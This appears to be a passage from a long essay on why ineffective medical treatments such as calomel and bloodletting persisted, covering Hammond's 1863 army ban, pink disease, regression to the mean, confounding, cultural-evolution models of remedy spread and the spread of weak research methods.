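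By the 1870s leading doctors no longer believed that salivation corrected disease. Hutchinson advised avoiding it because it forced patients to stop the treatment too soon, and Yandell wrote that experience had "fully refuted" the idea. Yandell nonetheless used another sign in the same way. In cholera he gave calomel until the bowels again produced what he took for bile, and he had never seen a patient die after this happened. Normal stools return as patients recover from cholera, so his record would have looked just as good if the calomel had done nothing. When he heard that experiments on dogs showed that calomel reduced the flow of bile, he replied that a hundred years of clinical experience were worth more.

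### Calomel and Hammond's order

Doctors had even less chance to notice that calomel did not help with fevers than with syphilis, because they gave it to so many patients. One defender of reform, writing in *Editorial and Miscellaneous* in July 1863, compared colleagues who prescribed calomel when they could not make a diagnosis to card players who lead trumps when in doubt. They could always find some authority in the library to support them. *Calomel Through the Career of William A. Hammond* describes the doctrine of "heroic" dosing, under which doctors were to give enough of the drug to produce visible effects.

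William Hammond became Surgeon General of the Union Army in April 1862, during the American Civil War, and was in a position to see the effects of mercury across a whole army. He set up hospital inspections and better patient records. On 4 May 1863 he removed calomel from the army's list of supplied medicines. Hammond, in *Calomel and Tartar Emetic Stricken from the Supply Table of the Army*, cited reports of "innumerable cases of profuse salivation" and of gangrene caused by mercury, and said he saw no other way to restrain its use. He also removed tartar emetic, the antimony compound on which Dietl's pneumonia patients had fared so badly, because army records had "conclusively proved" that soldiers did as well without it.

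*The Medical “Rebellion” within the Union Army* (Carrino, 2016) describes a real case of gangrene in Carleton Burgan, a soldier who took calomel for pneumonia in 1862. Two days later he had an ulcer on his tongue, and the gangrene that followed destroyed his palate, right cheek and right eye. A June 1863 column, also titled *Editorial and Miscellaneous*, reports that so many soldiers at Cairo, Illinois, were salivating that a nurse appealed in the *Chicago Tribune* for rags to soak up the saliva.

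A month after the order, the American Medical Association met in Chicago and appointed a committee, with a member from each state, to look into it. Most of the committee strongly favoured the two drugs, and the rest opposed them just as strongly. An army doctor named Cox blamed the trouble on incompetent surgeons whom state governors had appointed and who treated the liver as "the pack-horse of the human system". The delegates nevertheless condemned the order as "unwise and unnecessary". In their resolutions, which *The American Medical Association* prints in full, they complained that the order insulted military surgeons and conflicted with professional opinion, but they gave no figures on what happened to patients.

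Hammond's own argument had the same weakness. Two months after the order, a hostile *Editorial* demanded that he publish the number of salivation and gangrene cases, with the hospitals and regiments where they occurred. The request was fair, but he had not published those figures or the records on tartar emetic. Instead, on 12 June he sent eminent doctors a questionnaire asking whether they considered the drugs indispensable and whether the drugs had done more harm than good. The answers could show what doctors believed, but the doctors had formed those beliefs without comparing treated and untreated patients.

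*Calomel in the Army*, a surgeon's protest against a ban on the drug, shows how its violent effects could count in its favour. The surgeon argued that a medicine's usefulness lay in its power, so banning calomel for being powerful made no sense. He compared it to steam and electricity, which are dangerous until an educated man controls them. But the owner of a steam engine will soon notice if it does nothing useful, whereas a drug can act powerfully on the gums and bowels without affecting the disease. The surgeon also complained that thirteen of the fifteen inspectors and senior medical officers he had met came from a part of New England where nobody caught intermittent fever. This was a better objection, since they may not have known how such patients usually fared.

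The ban was narrower than its critics suggested. Hammond's questionnaire, reprinted in *Calomel and Tartar Emetic as Remedial Agents*, listed seven other mercury preparations that the army still supplied and noted that surgeons could get calomel by special request. The journal that printed it called both banned drugs indispensable to medicine but welcomed the order for stopping their abuse.

Hammond lost his post the following year and left the army in August 1864, after a court-martial convicted him of irregularities in buying supplies. Secretary of War Edwin Stanton had never wanted him as Surgeon General. Carrino argues that the calomel affair gave Stanton his chance to remove him, while House Divided's *Hammond, William Alexander* says only that the order lost him support among doctors. The army restored his rank in 1879, but doctors kept prescribing calomel into the 20th century. For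 malarial fevers, however, most had switched to quinine by 1872, when Yandell noted that it worked so well that few doctors still thought of calomel.

### Teething powders and pink disease

Yandell thought that calomel was "preeminently the medicine for infants". In his view the danger was salivation, and if a patient escaped that, "the mischief from it is never serious". He urged caution only once a child had its first teeth. Many parents gave their babies calomel without knowing it. An analysis printed in *Teething Syrups and Powders* in 1870 found that Stedman's Teething Powder was 42% calomel and that the rest seemed to be inert. Makers did not have to list the ingredients, according to Australian Pharmacist's *Infant soothing powders*.

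In the first half of the 20th century, doctors in Europe, North America and Australia saw many small children with pink disease, or acrodynia. The children became listless and irritable and avoided light, and their hands and feet turned pink and painful. Some lost hair and teeth. In Cincinnati, the paediatrician Josef Warkany suspected arsenic or thallium poisoning and had his patients' urine tested, but the tests found mercury. Hirschman, Feingold and Boylen (1995) recount in *Mercury in House Paint as a Cause of Acrodynia* that he and Donald Hubbard published the finding in 1948 and that other reports soon supported it.

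Doctors had missed the cause for decades, partly because so few of the children who took mercury fell ill. eMedicine gives a rate of up to 1 in 500, with about a tenth of cases fatal. At 1 in 500, a doctor who knew of a hundred babies taking the powder had an 82% chance (0.998^100) of seeing no pink disease among them, and about one in every 5,000 babies exposed would die.

The connection was also hard to see because the illness was most common at about nine months, according to StatPearls, when babies are teething anyway. Parents gave the powder to fretful babies, and mercury made some babies fretful, so a parent could easily mistake the first signs of poisoning for more teething trouble and give another dose. *Mercury exposure, pink disease and Young's syndrome* (Brown, Hendley and Ahmad, 2025) describes a boy who developed pink disease after his mother rubbed the powder on his gums for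 12 weeks, starting when he was six months old.

The British government was slow to accept the link. In 1952 an MP complained that the analysis printed on the packets left out the mercury, according to Hansard, the record of Parliament. That April the Ministry of Health dismissed a report of kidney disease from the powders as "inconclusive" (Hansard, 24 April 1952). By June 1954 it had issued no public warning, only a note to the editors of women's magazines (Hansard, 4 June 1954). Child welfare clinics were still giving out mercury powders in March 1955, when a junior minister told the Commons that the powders had "a proper place in medical treatment" (Hansard, 7 March 1955).

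A week later, the health minister, Iain Macleod, gave his reasons for doubt (Hansard, 14 March 1955). He said that many children with pink disease had no known contact with mercury, and that the great majority of children who took mercury stayed well. In 1952 and 1953, doctors had attributed the deaths of 64 children under five to pink disease, but only two of the death certificates also listed mercury poisoning.

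These facts are weaker evidence against mercury than they seem. If parents did not know that the powder contained mercury, asking them about mercury would not reveal it. Doctors would seldom write mercury poisoning on a death certificate unless they already suspected it, so the certificates could not independently show how common it was. Most exposed children stayed well, but that would be true even if mercury caused every case of pink disease. Macleod needed to know whether the disease was more common among children who took the powders than among those who did not. He did allow that a few infants might be exceptionally sensitive to mercury, which is close to the explanation doctors give now.

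*Was Young's syndrome caused by exposure to mercury in childhood?* (1993) dates the removal of calomel from British teething powders to 1955. StatPearls gives 585 deaths from pink disease in England for 1939–48, or about 58 a year, and seven for 1955. Macleod's count averages 32 a year for 1952 and 1953, so deaths were already falling before the last calomel powders were withdrawn. Some makers may have changed their recipes earlier, and doctors had been reading about mercury since 1948.

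A fall over time misled Hartshorne about pneumonia, but other evidence also links mercury to pink disease. The disease had "virtually disappeared" by the time *Mercury as a health hazard* (Curtis, Ferguson and colleagues, 1987) described a boy who developed it after breathing mercury vapour. It also returned among babies in Argentina whose nappies had been treated with a mercury fungicide, according to *Five Hundred Years of Mercury Exposure and Adaptation*. The same review notes that doctors did not find it in the mass mercury poisonings in Japan, and calls the link complex. Researchers suspect that some children inherit a sensitivity to mercury, but have not established why one baby in several hundred fell ill while the others took the same powder and seemed well.

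## Why patients seem to improve under a useless treatment

Doctors who trusted mercury or bloodletting had seen patients get better after the treatment and concluded that the treatment was the cause. People today draw the same conclusion about remedies they have good reason to doubt. Redelmeier and Shafir (2024), in *Post Hoc Bias in Treatment Decisions*, measured how strong this tendency is. "Post hoc" comes from a Latin phrase meaning "after this, therefore because of this".

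In one study, 1,497 members of the public each read a short story about a patient who tries a doubtful remedy, and then said whether the patient should continue. In one story, a retired professor who is going bald applies horse shampoo every day, although researchers generally agree that it does not make hair grow. People were randomly assigned to read that the patient's condition was better or unchanged. In a further test, someone posing as a customer asked 100 pharmacists for advice about taking vitamin B12 for tiredness.

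| Remedy | Advised continuing if better | Advised continuing if unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| A friend's leftover antibiotic for a sore throat | 45% | 17% |
| Sugar powder for insomnia | 83% | 17% |
| Acupuncture for neck pain | 87% | 30% (29 of 98) |
| Copper bracelet for wrist pain | 78% | 25% |
| Horse shampoo for baldness | 65% | 7% |
| Vitamin B12 for tiredness, despite normal B12 levels | 80% | 33% |
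| Vitamin B12 for tiredness (pharmacists) | 82% | 63% |

Not all of this is a mistake, since an improvement is usually some evidence for a remedy, and a copper bracelet is little trouble to keep wearing. Redelmeier and Shafir did not ask people for their reasons, or how likely they thought the patient was to improve anyway. The mistake is clearest with the horse shampoo, because everyone had just read that it does not work, yet 65% of those who read of an improvement advised the professor to go on with it. An improvement made less difference to the pharmacists' answers, mainly because most of them recommended the vitamin even when it had changed nothing.

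How strongly a patient's improvement supports a treatment depends on what else could have caused it. Several other causes are common, and each requires a different comparison to detect.

### Natural recovery

*Natural recovery* is improvement that would have come without any treatment. A doctor prescribes something for a sore throat and hears a week later that the throat is fine. According to Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical trials, 82% of sore throat patients who received no treatment or a placebo (a dummy treatment) had no symptoms after a week. Antibiotics do relieve the soreness by the third day, but a patient's recovery within a week is almost no evidence that the drug helped.

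To judge a drug, a doctor needs to know how many similar patients recover in the same time without it. The early sores of syphilis heal by themselves, but doctors lacked that figure for four centuries. *Bridging the divide between causal illusions in the laboratory and the real world* notes that people believe most strongly in alternative medicine for conditions that often clear up on their own. We would expect this pattern if most of the apparent successes were natural recoveries.

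### Regression to the mean

*Regression to the mean* is the tendency of an extreme measurement to be followed by one nearer the average. Pain and blood pressure vary from day to day, and patients usually seek help on a bad day. The next measurement will probably be better even if the underlying illness has not changed. If m is the average score and r is the correlation between two measurements of the same person, then

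E[later | first = y] = m + r(y − m)

The left side is the average later score of people whose first score was y. If r is 1, they stay where they were, and if r is 0, they return all the way to the average.

Suppose that symptom scores average 50, with higher scores being worse, and that the correlation r between patients' first and later scores is 0.5. If a doctor treats patients who score 70, their expected later score is 50 + 0.5 × (70 − 50) = 60, so they improve by 10 points on average even if the treatment does nothing. If the treatment harms them by 4 points, they will average 64, and the doctor will still see an improvement of 6. Patients who start at 90 will fall by 20 points on average under a useless treatment, so it will seem to help the sickest patients most.

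Bland (2004), a statistician, illustrates the formula with the pulses of 185 students, which two observers measured in turn. The average was 72.6 beats a minute, and the correlation between the two readings was 0.675. Students whose first reading was above 90 averaged 100.2 on that reading. The formula predicts an average of 91.2 for their second reading, and they averaged 90.4, although nobody had treated them.

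He also describes an Australian trial that admitted patients because their blood pressure was high. Diastolic pressure (the lower of the two numbers in a reading) fell by 12.2 points in patients on the drug and by 6.6 in those on a placebo. A doctor who saw only the patients on the drug would have credited it with about twice its real effect. The placebo also seemed to work better in more serious cases. Pressure fell by 5.0 points in placebo patients who started between 95 and 99, and by 9.2 in those who started between 105 and 109.

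The formula assumes that the average and spread stay the same and that the two measurements have a straight-line relation. Real data can violate these assumptions. Linden (2013), in *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives*, examined 34 people with low scores for physical health who had received no intervention. Calculations assuming a bell-shaped distribution predicted a rise of 3.4 points over three months, but the actual rise was 8.3, from 36.65 to 44.93. It is therefore safer to follow a group of untreated patients with equally extreme scores than to rely on the formula.

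A program in Camden, New Jersey, shows how large the error can be. Nurses and social workers visited patients who were often in hospital, helped them with their medicines and went with them to appointments. The program became nationally known, and other cities copied it. *Health Care Hotspotting* (Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) randomly assigned 800 patients to the program or to usual care. Program patients' probability of a hospital admission was 38 percentage points lower in the six months after they joined than in the six months before. But 62.3% of them returned to hospital within 180 days, compared with 61.7% of patients in usual care.

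The rules for entering the trial explain much of the fall. Patients could join only if they had already been admitted at least once in the previous six months, so the earlier rate was bound to be close to 100%. When the researchers used the period 12 to 18 months before as the starting point, the same patients appeared to get worse by 29 points. The trial could have missed a small benefit, but it ruled out a reduction of more than about 6 points.

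Companies that sell programs for chronic illness have an interest in leaving out the control group. Linden writes that they have long argued for judging the programs without one, although people in the field know that patients' results will improve through regression to the mean.

### The choice of whom to treat

A doctor may compare treated with untreated patients and still get the wrong answer if the two groups were different to begin with. *Confounding* is a difference between the compared groups, other than the method, that affects the outcome. Suppose that doctors think a harsh treatment too dangerous for very weak patients and give it mostly to mild cases. These numbers are invented:

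| | Deaths among treated patients | Deaths among untreated patients |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 80 of 800 (10%) | 10 of 200 (5%) |
| Severe cases | 100 of 200 (50%) | 320 of 800 (40%) |
| All cases | 180 of 1,000 (18%) | 330 of 1,000 (33%) |

The treatment doubles the death rate in mild cases and raises it from 40% to 50% in severe ones. In the bottom row, it appears to nearly halve the death rate because most of the treated patients had a mild illness. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. At these rates, 600 of the 2,000 patients would have died if doctors had treated everyone, and 450 if they had treated no one.

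Confounding can also count against a treatment if doctors keep it for their sickest patients, as Dietl may have done with bleeding.

Comparing patients of equal severity corrects the error in the table, but only because the table records severity. Doctors also act on things they never write down, such as how a patient looks or whether the family can manage at home. Among the severe cases, they might still pick the stronger patients for treatment unless they drew lots to decide whom to treat.

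### Other care and expectation

Patients who start a treatment usually change other things too. Hartman (2009), in *Why do ineffective treatments seem helpful?*, points out that someone worried enough to see a doctor may also start to sleep more, eat better or take another practitioner's medicine. In a hospital, the patient also gets rest, food and nursing. The same problem applies to evidence against bloodletting. Bennett, who opposed the practice, did not bleed his pneumonia patients in Edinburgh, but he also gave them nourishing food. To separate the treatment's effect from the others, a doctor needs a second group that gets the same food and nursing but not the treatment.

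A confident doctor can lead patients to expect improvement, and that expectation can bring about real improvement. This is the *placebo effect* in the strict sense. Patients may also say they feel better when they do not, out of politeness or because they don't want to have wasted their money. Hartman describes how doctors encourage this unintentionally. A doctor who expects success asks questions that invite a favourable answer, and when the patient gives one, the doctor's visible pleasure makes the patient more certain.

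A comparison with untreated patients cannot isolate these effects, because those patients know they received nothing. The comparison has to be with a sham treatment that patients cannot tell from the real one. Suppose 45% of patients improve with no treatment, 60% with a sham pill and 60% with the real pill. The real pill's ingredients then do nothing, and the extra 15 points come from expectation, polite answers or the attention that goes with taking a pill. Some of those patients may really be in less pain, but a harmless pill would have given them the same relief, so their improvement is a poor reason to use a toxic treatment such as mercury.

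People often call all the improvement in a placebo group "the placebo effect", which exaggerates the power of expectation. *Comparison of veterinary drugs and veterinary homeopathy* lists natural recovery, regression to the mean and nursing among the other causes of improvement. The 6.6-point fall in the Australian placebo group may include some of each, but nobody can separate them because every group in the trial took a pill.

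### Patients who drop out of view

Suppose 100 patients take a useless pill and 50 of them recover. Forty of those who recovered come back to the doctor, but only ten of the others do, because the rest have died or gone elsewhere. The doctor sees 50 patients again, and 80% of them are well. This can happen even if the doctor records every visit honestly. The same effect can make a treatment look worse than it is, since patients who feel well may see no reason to come back.

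The solution is to count everyone who began, in both groups, and to find out what happened to the missing patients. Finkelstein and colleagues used hospital records to trace 782 of the 800 patients, and counted each in their assigned group, whether or not they took part in the program.

Yang, Wiest and colleagues (2023) argue in *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial* that this method hid a benefit. The team, which included staff of the organization that ran the program, found that patients who took part more had fewer readmissions. They may be right, because a program can hardly help people who never meet its nurses. But some patients were hard to reach because they had no telephone or stable home, and such people may return to hospital more often with or without the program. A fair comparison would need control patients who would have taken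 part just as much, but researchers can only estimate who those patients were because nobody offered the program to the control group.

### Why more experience does not help

Luck evens out over a doctor's career, but natural recovery and regression to the mean make the treatment look effective in one patient after another. Suppose that 75% of patients recover with or without a drug. A doctor who gives it to 100 patients can estimate the recovery rate to within about 8 percentage points, and one who gives it to 10,000 can estimate it to within 1 point. Neither learns how many would have recovered without the drug, so the extra patients make the second doctor more confident without showing whether the drug works.

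People may overrate a useless treatment even when they can see how untreated patients fare. Barberia, Vadillo and Rodríguez-Ferreiro (2019), in *Persistence of Causal Illusions After Extensive Training*, showed 150 psychology students the records of imaginary patients, one at a time. Three quarters of the patients took a drug, and the recovery rate was three quarters both with and without it. Half of the students rated the drug after 48 patients and the other half after 288. Seeing more patients did not lower the ratings. The students who saw 288 gave the drug an average of 55 on a scale from 0 to 100.

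Their other answers suggest why. They estimated that 72 out of 100 new patients would recover with the drug, which was nearly right, but only 58 without it. By then each of them had seen 72 untreated patients, and 54 of those (75%) had recovered. The students who first answered after 48 patients saw the rest too, and answered the same questions again after every 48. Their final rating was lower, at 44, but still far too high. Barberia and colleagues suggest that the repeated questions made these students pay attention to recovery without the drug.

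Doctors are in a worse position than the students, because they choose whom to treat. *The Lack of Side Effects of an Ineffective Treatment* (Blanco, Barberia and Matute, 2014) reports that people who are free to decide usually give a treatment more than half the time. Treating this often strengthens the illusion that the treatment works and leaves fewer untreated cases for comparison. Timing adds to the problem when an illness recurs. *A New View of Statistics* describes a patient who starts a therapy when the symptoms are at their worst, improves, stops, and takes it again at the next bad spell. Each improvement looks like more evidence that the therapy works.

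Redelmeier and Shafir doubt that knowing about the bias is enough to remove it. Training people to compare what happens with and without a supposed cause may help more. Barberia, Blanco and colleagues (2013) gave teenagers this training in *Implementation and Assessment of an Intervention to Debias Adolescents against Causal Illusions*. The teenagers then gave lower ratings to a supposed cause that did nothing, partly because they chose to try it less often and so saw more cases without it. They still recognized a cause that had a real effect.

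## How a useless practice keeps a good reputation

The students who overrated a useless drug had at least read the patients' records. Most people take up a treatment on much less evidence. They hear about it from a neighbour, a teacher or a book, and may reason that a remedy would not have lasted for centuries unless it did some good.

### The argument from long survival

Some researchers who study cultural evolution, the way customs change as people learn them from one another, defend a version of this reasoning. People tend to copy those who do well and drop practices that disappoint them, and people with harmful customs may have fewer children to pass them on to. Over many generations, useful practices should accumulate even if nobody understands them. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* holds that this process can produce adaptations "far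 more sophisticated than any single genius could invent".

The example of bitter manioc comes from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. This root contains cyanide, and cooks have to leach and toast it thoroughly to make it safe. Even amounts of cyanide too small to taste do serious harm over the years. A cook who skipped a step would probably notice nothing wrong and conclude that the step was unnecessary, so she would do better to trust the tradition than her own experience. Henrich also helped show that food taboos for pregnant and breastfeeding women in Fiji single out the most toxic sea animals, as *Food Taboos and Cultural Beliefs Influence Food Choice and Dietary Preferences* recounts.

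Some old medicine did work. *How Feedback Biases Give Ineffective Medical Treatments a Good Reputation* (de Barra, Eriksson and Strimling, 2014) mentions Yoruba healers in West Africa who carried smallpox scabs, which they could use to cause a mild infection that left the patient immune. Artemisinin, now a key malaria drug, was part of ancient Chinese medicine.

Such cases show that a tradition can be right for reasons its followers could not have given, but not how often this happens, since we know about only the cases that science later confirmed. Bloodletting also lasted for thousands of years. Long survival is strong evidence for a remedy only if useless remedies usually disappear sooner. A useless practice is likely to disappear when results are quick and clear, as with a fish trap that catches no fish, but this is much less likely when patients often recover anyway.

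A harmful treatment might also survive because it discourages people from faking illness. *Aversive medical treatments signal a need for support* presents a mathematical model of a community in which some people pretend to be ill to get care. Care is worth more to the sick than to pretenders, so an unpleasant treatment can deter the pretenders while the sick still accept it. Caring for the sick then becomes worthwhile again. If this explained bloodletting, its long survival would be evidence that it was socially useful, but losing blood still would not have made patients healthier.

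### Why a useless remedy can spread faster

Tanaka, Kendal and Laland (2009), in *From Traditional Medicine to Witchcraft*, worked out how a remedy spreads if sick people simply copy what they see others using. In the simplest case, people fall ill once and use the remedy only while they are ill. Each user wins converts at a steady rate until he recovers, dies or gives the remedy up. On average,

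converts per user = conversion rate / (recovery rate + death rate + abandonment rate)

If the result is above 1, the remedy can spread, and if it is below 1, the remedy will die out.

Suppose that a sick person using a remedy wins 12 converts a year, and that the illness lasts two months on average, so users recover at a rate of 6 a year. A useless remedy does not change the recovery rate, and its users abandon it at a rate of 3 a year. An effective remedy doubles the recovery rate to 12, and its more satisfied users abandon it at a rate of only 1. If we ignore deaths, each user of the useless remedy wins 12/9 = 1.33 converts, and each user of the effective one wins 12/13 = 0.92. The effective remedy dies out because its users get well and stop using it, so fewer people see it.

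Tanaka and colleagues found that effective remedies have an advantage when people keep using a remedy, or showing it to others, after they recover, and also when the illness keeps coming back. The table adds each condition to the example, using their values of 1.2 converts a year from a healthy user and an average of six months between illnesses.

| | Converts per user, useless remedy | Converts per user, effective remedy |
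|---|---|---|
| One illness, remedy visible only during it | 1.33 | 0.92 |
| One illness, remedy also visible afterwards | 1.60 | 2.03 |
| Repeated illness, remedy visible only during it | 1.82 | 2.40 |

In the second row, 12 out of 13 users of the effective remedy recover before they abandon it, and they then display it for another year on average. Only two thirds of the useless remedy's users recover before they abandon it, and they give it up after about four months. In the third row, satisfied users return to the effective remedy each time they fall ill, which gives other people more chances to see it. A remedy that prevents the next illness loses this advantage, so the model predicts that preventive treatments will spread less easily than cures.

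The result also depends on how patient people are. Tanaka and colleagues assume that users abandon a remedy at the rate r·e^(−aR), where R is the recovery rate with the remedy, r is the abandonment rate when nobody recovers, and a measures how strongly recovery affects the decision. In the simplest case, the remedy that spreads best is the one that makes R + r·e^(−aR) as small as possible, which happens at

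R = ln(ar)/a

With Tanaka and colleagues' standard values, a = 0.5 and r = 40.17, the remedy that spreads best has a recovery rate, R, of 6. This equals the recovery rate without treatment, so the remedy is completely useless, but the exact match comes from their choice of r. If users are more patient and r is 10, the remedy that spreads best has an R of 3.2 and nearly doubles the length of the illness. If they are less patient and r is 200, it has an R of 9.2 and speeds up recovery by about half. Tanaka and colleagues suggest that people will be slow to abandon traditional remedies and those that took effort to learn.

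Chance also affects which remedies survive. In the first example, a useless remedy that starts with a single user has a 75% chance of dying out, even though each user converts 1.33 others on average. Good remedies can die out in the same way, so a remedy's disappearance is weak evidence that it didn't work.

The model explains why the argument from survival works better for food than for medicine. Hunger returns every day, nobody recovers from it without eating, and people soon give up a method that yields no food. By contrast, owners have treated lame horses by burning the tissue (cautery) for thousands of years. Tanaka and colleagues report that the practice was still common in many countries although it had proved ineffective in trials.

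The model's weakest assumption is that people copy a remedy without regard to its results. The paper defends this by pointing out how much an observer would need to know to judge a remedy, including whether the other person has the same illness and would have recovered anyway. It also accepts that only effective remedies would spread if people strongly preferred ones that worked. The model fits home remedies better than bloodletting by doctors, who often learned the practice from a teacher and went on using it long after any one patient had recovered.

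People who judge remedies by their results may also credit the wrong one. Hong (2023), in *The Cultural Evolution of Medical Technologies*, models patients who switch to a second treatment if the first hasn't worked after a certain time, and who credit their recovery to whichever they took last. Suppose that patients recover in 10 days on average with a useless remedy and in 5 with a good one, with a standard deviation of 2 days for both. If they wait 8 days before switching, and newcomers start with the remedy earlier patients believed in, about 93% of people eventually try the good remedy first. If they wait only 4 days, this falls to 59%, because many who began with the good remedy recover after switching and credit the useless one. Hong saw something similar among the Nuosu in southwest China, who often told him about the successes of traditional healing but mentioned only when he asked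 that they had gone to a hospital first.

### What patients tell each other

A patient who asks others how they fared on a treatment may not get representative answers. De Barra and colleagues tested this using online reviews of the Atkins diet, a low-carbohydrate diet for losing weight. They collected 1,359 Amazon reviews of the Atkins book, of which 587 gave both the weight change and the time it took, and compared these with a clinical trial that had randomly assigned 77 women to the diet. After about six months, 64 of 69 reviewers (93%) reported losing 10 kg or more, compared with 19 of 71 trial participants (27%). The reviewers' average loss was about 25 kg, while trials of the diet found an average of about 7 kg.

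The most likely explanation is that people who lost little weight seldom wrote reviews. De Barra and colleagues found a similar gap in each of ten periods between 1996 and 2012, whereas planted reviews would probably cluster around new editions of the book. Missing reviews may not explain the whole gap, because a reviewer who reports on six months of dieting has stuck to the diet, while some trial participants may have lapsed. Either way, the reviews would mislead prospective dieters, who cannot know in advance whether they will stick to the diet.

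De Barra and colleagues found a smaller gap for four herbal and vitamin products sold to couples trying to have a child. Among reviewers who had used a product for about one menstrual cycle, 100 of 190 (53%) reported a pregnancy. In a German study of women trying to conceive, 129 of 340 (38%) became pregnant in the first cycle. The German women should have had the higher pregnancy rate, because the researchers taught them to time intercourse and left out couples with fertility problems, while many of the reviewers had already been trying for a year or more.

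In a further experiment, 100 people chose between two diets after reading three reviews of each. One diet had ordinary Amazon reviews, and the other had reviews that de Barra and colleagues had selected and edited to match the results of clinical studies. People strongly preferred the diet with the ordinary reviews. The star ratings seem to have caused this preference, because larger reported weight losses made no difference when the ratings were equal.

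A worse treatment can have a better reputation even if patients are equally reluctant to report failures of any treatment. Suppose that half of all patients recover fully whatever they take. A good treatment leaves the other half partly improved, and a useless one leaves them very ill. If everyone except the very ill talks about the result, every report on the useless treatment will describe a full recovery, but only half of those on the good one will. De Barra and colleagues prove that for any treatment with varying results, there could be a worse one that looks better under some bias of this kind. The proof does not show how often this happens in practice.

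### Remedies that seem right

Even accurate reports may not end a useless practice if people find it so plausible that they hardly try anything else. In *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions*, Saral, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked 480 people to feed nine plants in a virtual field. Blue nutrients cost 2 points each, yellow ones 6 and red ones 10. Neither the colour of a nutrient nor a second helping made any difference to the plants, so the best solution was to give each plant one blue nutrient. Participants did not know this. After each attempt they saw only their score, which depended partly on luck.

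Saral and colleagues arranged the participants in chains of four generations, with three people in each. Everyone made six attempts and then wrote advice for the next generation. From the second generation on, participants saw the advice and final scores of all three predecessors and chose one of them to learn from. The plants were grey in half the chains and coloured in the other half, where the colours made it tempting to match the nutrients to the plants.

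Scores rose by an estimated 17.2 points per generation with grey plants and 2.7 points with coloured plants, though the smaller rise could easily have been chance. The most common solution with coloured plants was to give each plant its own colour or, for the rest, a mix, such as blue and red for a purple plant. This took 98 points, compared with 18 for the best solution.

People with coloured plants chose the highest-scoring predecessor 78% of the time, compared with 72% in the grey chains, although Saral and colleagues had predicted that they would pay less attention to scores. The difference in scores seems to come from how much people experimented. With grey plants, 77.8% of the solutions people tried were unique, compared with 52.4% with coloured plants. People cannot learn that matching colours is a waste by choosing the best of three predecessors who all matched them. Saral and colleagues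 did not plan this analysis in advance, so the explanation is less certain than the difference in scores.

Randomness in the scores made the waste harder to see. Matching the colours scores 80 points less on average than the best solution, but would still beat it in about 30% of single contests. However, the scores were just as noisy with grey plants, and people given those still improved. The online game also lasted only four generations, much less time than a medical practice has had, so the coloured chains might have improved eventually.

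Miton, Claidière and Mercier (2015) argue in *Universal cognitive mechanisms explain the cultural success of bloodletting* that the practice appealed to people because they find it naturally plausible. They also considered whether it succeeded because it worked or because famous ancient physicians recommended it. Anthropological records show that many unrelated cultures have let blood, so the prestige of Western physicians cannot be the whole explanation. These cultures also bled people in different ways and for different complaints. If bleeding had spread because it worked, we would expect people to have settled on the illnesses that it helped.

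Miton and colleagues then had people in the United States, where bloodletting is not a common treatment, pass stories from one person to the next. Stories about bloodletting survived longer than stories about some other common therapies. In another experiment, a story about an accidental cut could turn into a story about bloodletting. The experiments show that the idea is easy to remember and reinvent, but not that people would let somebody bleed them. The prestige of ancient physicians may still have contributed a great deal to the practice's reputation in Europe.

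### How weak research methods spread

Scientists test claims more carefully than patients do, but they also learn their methods from other people. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, argue that weak research methods can spread when careers depend on the number of publications, even if nobody cheats or knows that the methods are weak. Hasty methods produce more publishable results, so the laboratories that use them train more of the next generation of scientists.

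They tested the logic with a simulation of 100 laboratories. One in ten new ideas that a laboratory tests is true, and the laboratory detects a true one 80% of the time. A more careful laboratory gets fewer false positives, which are results that support a false idea, but completes fewer studies. Journals publish every positive result on a new idea and no negative ones. The table applies their formulas to laboratories that test only new ideas, with care measured on a scale from 1 to 100.

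| Expected results in 100 rounds | Care = 75 | Care = 15 | Care = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies begun | 62.5 | 76.5 | 100 |
| False ideas that pass the test | 5% | 20% | 67% |
| True findings published | 5.0 | 6.1 | 8.0 |
| False findings published | 2.8 | 13.8 | 60.0 |
| Share of published findings that are false | 36% | 69% | 88% |

In the simulation, the least careful laboratory publishes almost nine times as much as the most careful one. It even publishes more true findings, but readers cannot tell which findings are true. In each round, an old laboratory closes and a new one copies the methods of a successful laboratory, with occasional small changes. All the laboratories start with a care level of 75. When that level is free to change, it falls over the generations and the share of false findings rises.

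Smaldino and McElreath thought that repeating published studies might stop laboratories from becoming less careful. In their model, a laboratory whose finding failed to repeat received a penalty 100 times as large as its gain from the finding. Even when half of all studies were repetitions, care still fell to a very low level, though more slowly.

Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the simulation from its written description and found a programming error. Laboratories were supposed to inherit their own rate of repeating studies, but the program always used the starting rate. In the corrected version, repetition at first became very common, because journals published repeated studies whatever the result and laboratories could do them carelessly. Once laboratories had become careless enough, they gained more from new but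 unreliable findings, and repetition declined. The main conclusion still held, as Smaldino and McElreath (2023) confirmed in their *Correction*.

The simulation shows that the argument is consistent, but real fields may differ from the simulation, especially where journals publish negative results or employers read papers instead of counting them. The argument applies to any field that judges researchers by how much they publish, and machine learning may be one. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* explains that methods will get worse only if researchers compete for jobs and can improve their publication records by being less rigorous.

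Smaldino and McElreath also looked for signs of the problem in actual research, using 44 reviews of work in the social and behavioural sciences published between 1960 and 2011. On average, a study had a 24% chance of detecting a small effect that really existed. This figure did not improve over the period, even though the psychologist Jacob Cohen had warned in 1962 that most studies in his field were too small to detect the effects being studied. Small studies are quick to do and easy to repeat until one gives a positive result, so their persistence fits the model. But they may also have persisted because many researchers could not afford large ones.

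## Wrong theories and stand-in measures

Rahimi called deep learning alchemy because engineers could not explain why their methods worked. But most doctors who went wrong had a theory, so medical history does not support his worry. Doctors who bled feverish patients could explain why this should help, as could those who told parents in the second half of the 20th century to lay babies on their fronts. Some of these theories were false. Others were partly true, and doctors relied on them without checking the outcome that mattered.

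### How humoral theory explained failures

The four fluids of humoral theory, called humours, were blood, phlegm, yellow bile and black bile. Qatar Digital Library's *Galenic Humoral Pathology* explains that physicians corrected an imbalance with diets, exercise, baths, drugs and occasionally bloodletting. Galen, a Greek physician of the 2nd century, wrote three works on bloodletting. Brain (1986) translated them and considers them by far the fullest ancient account of the practice.

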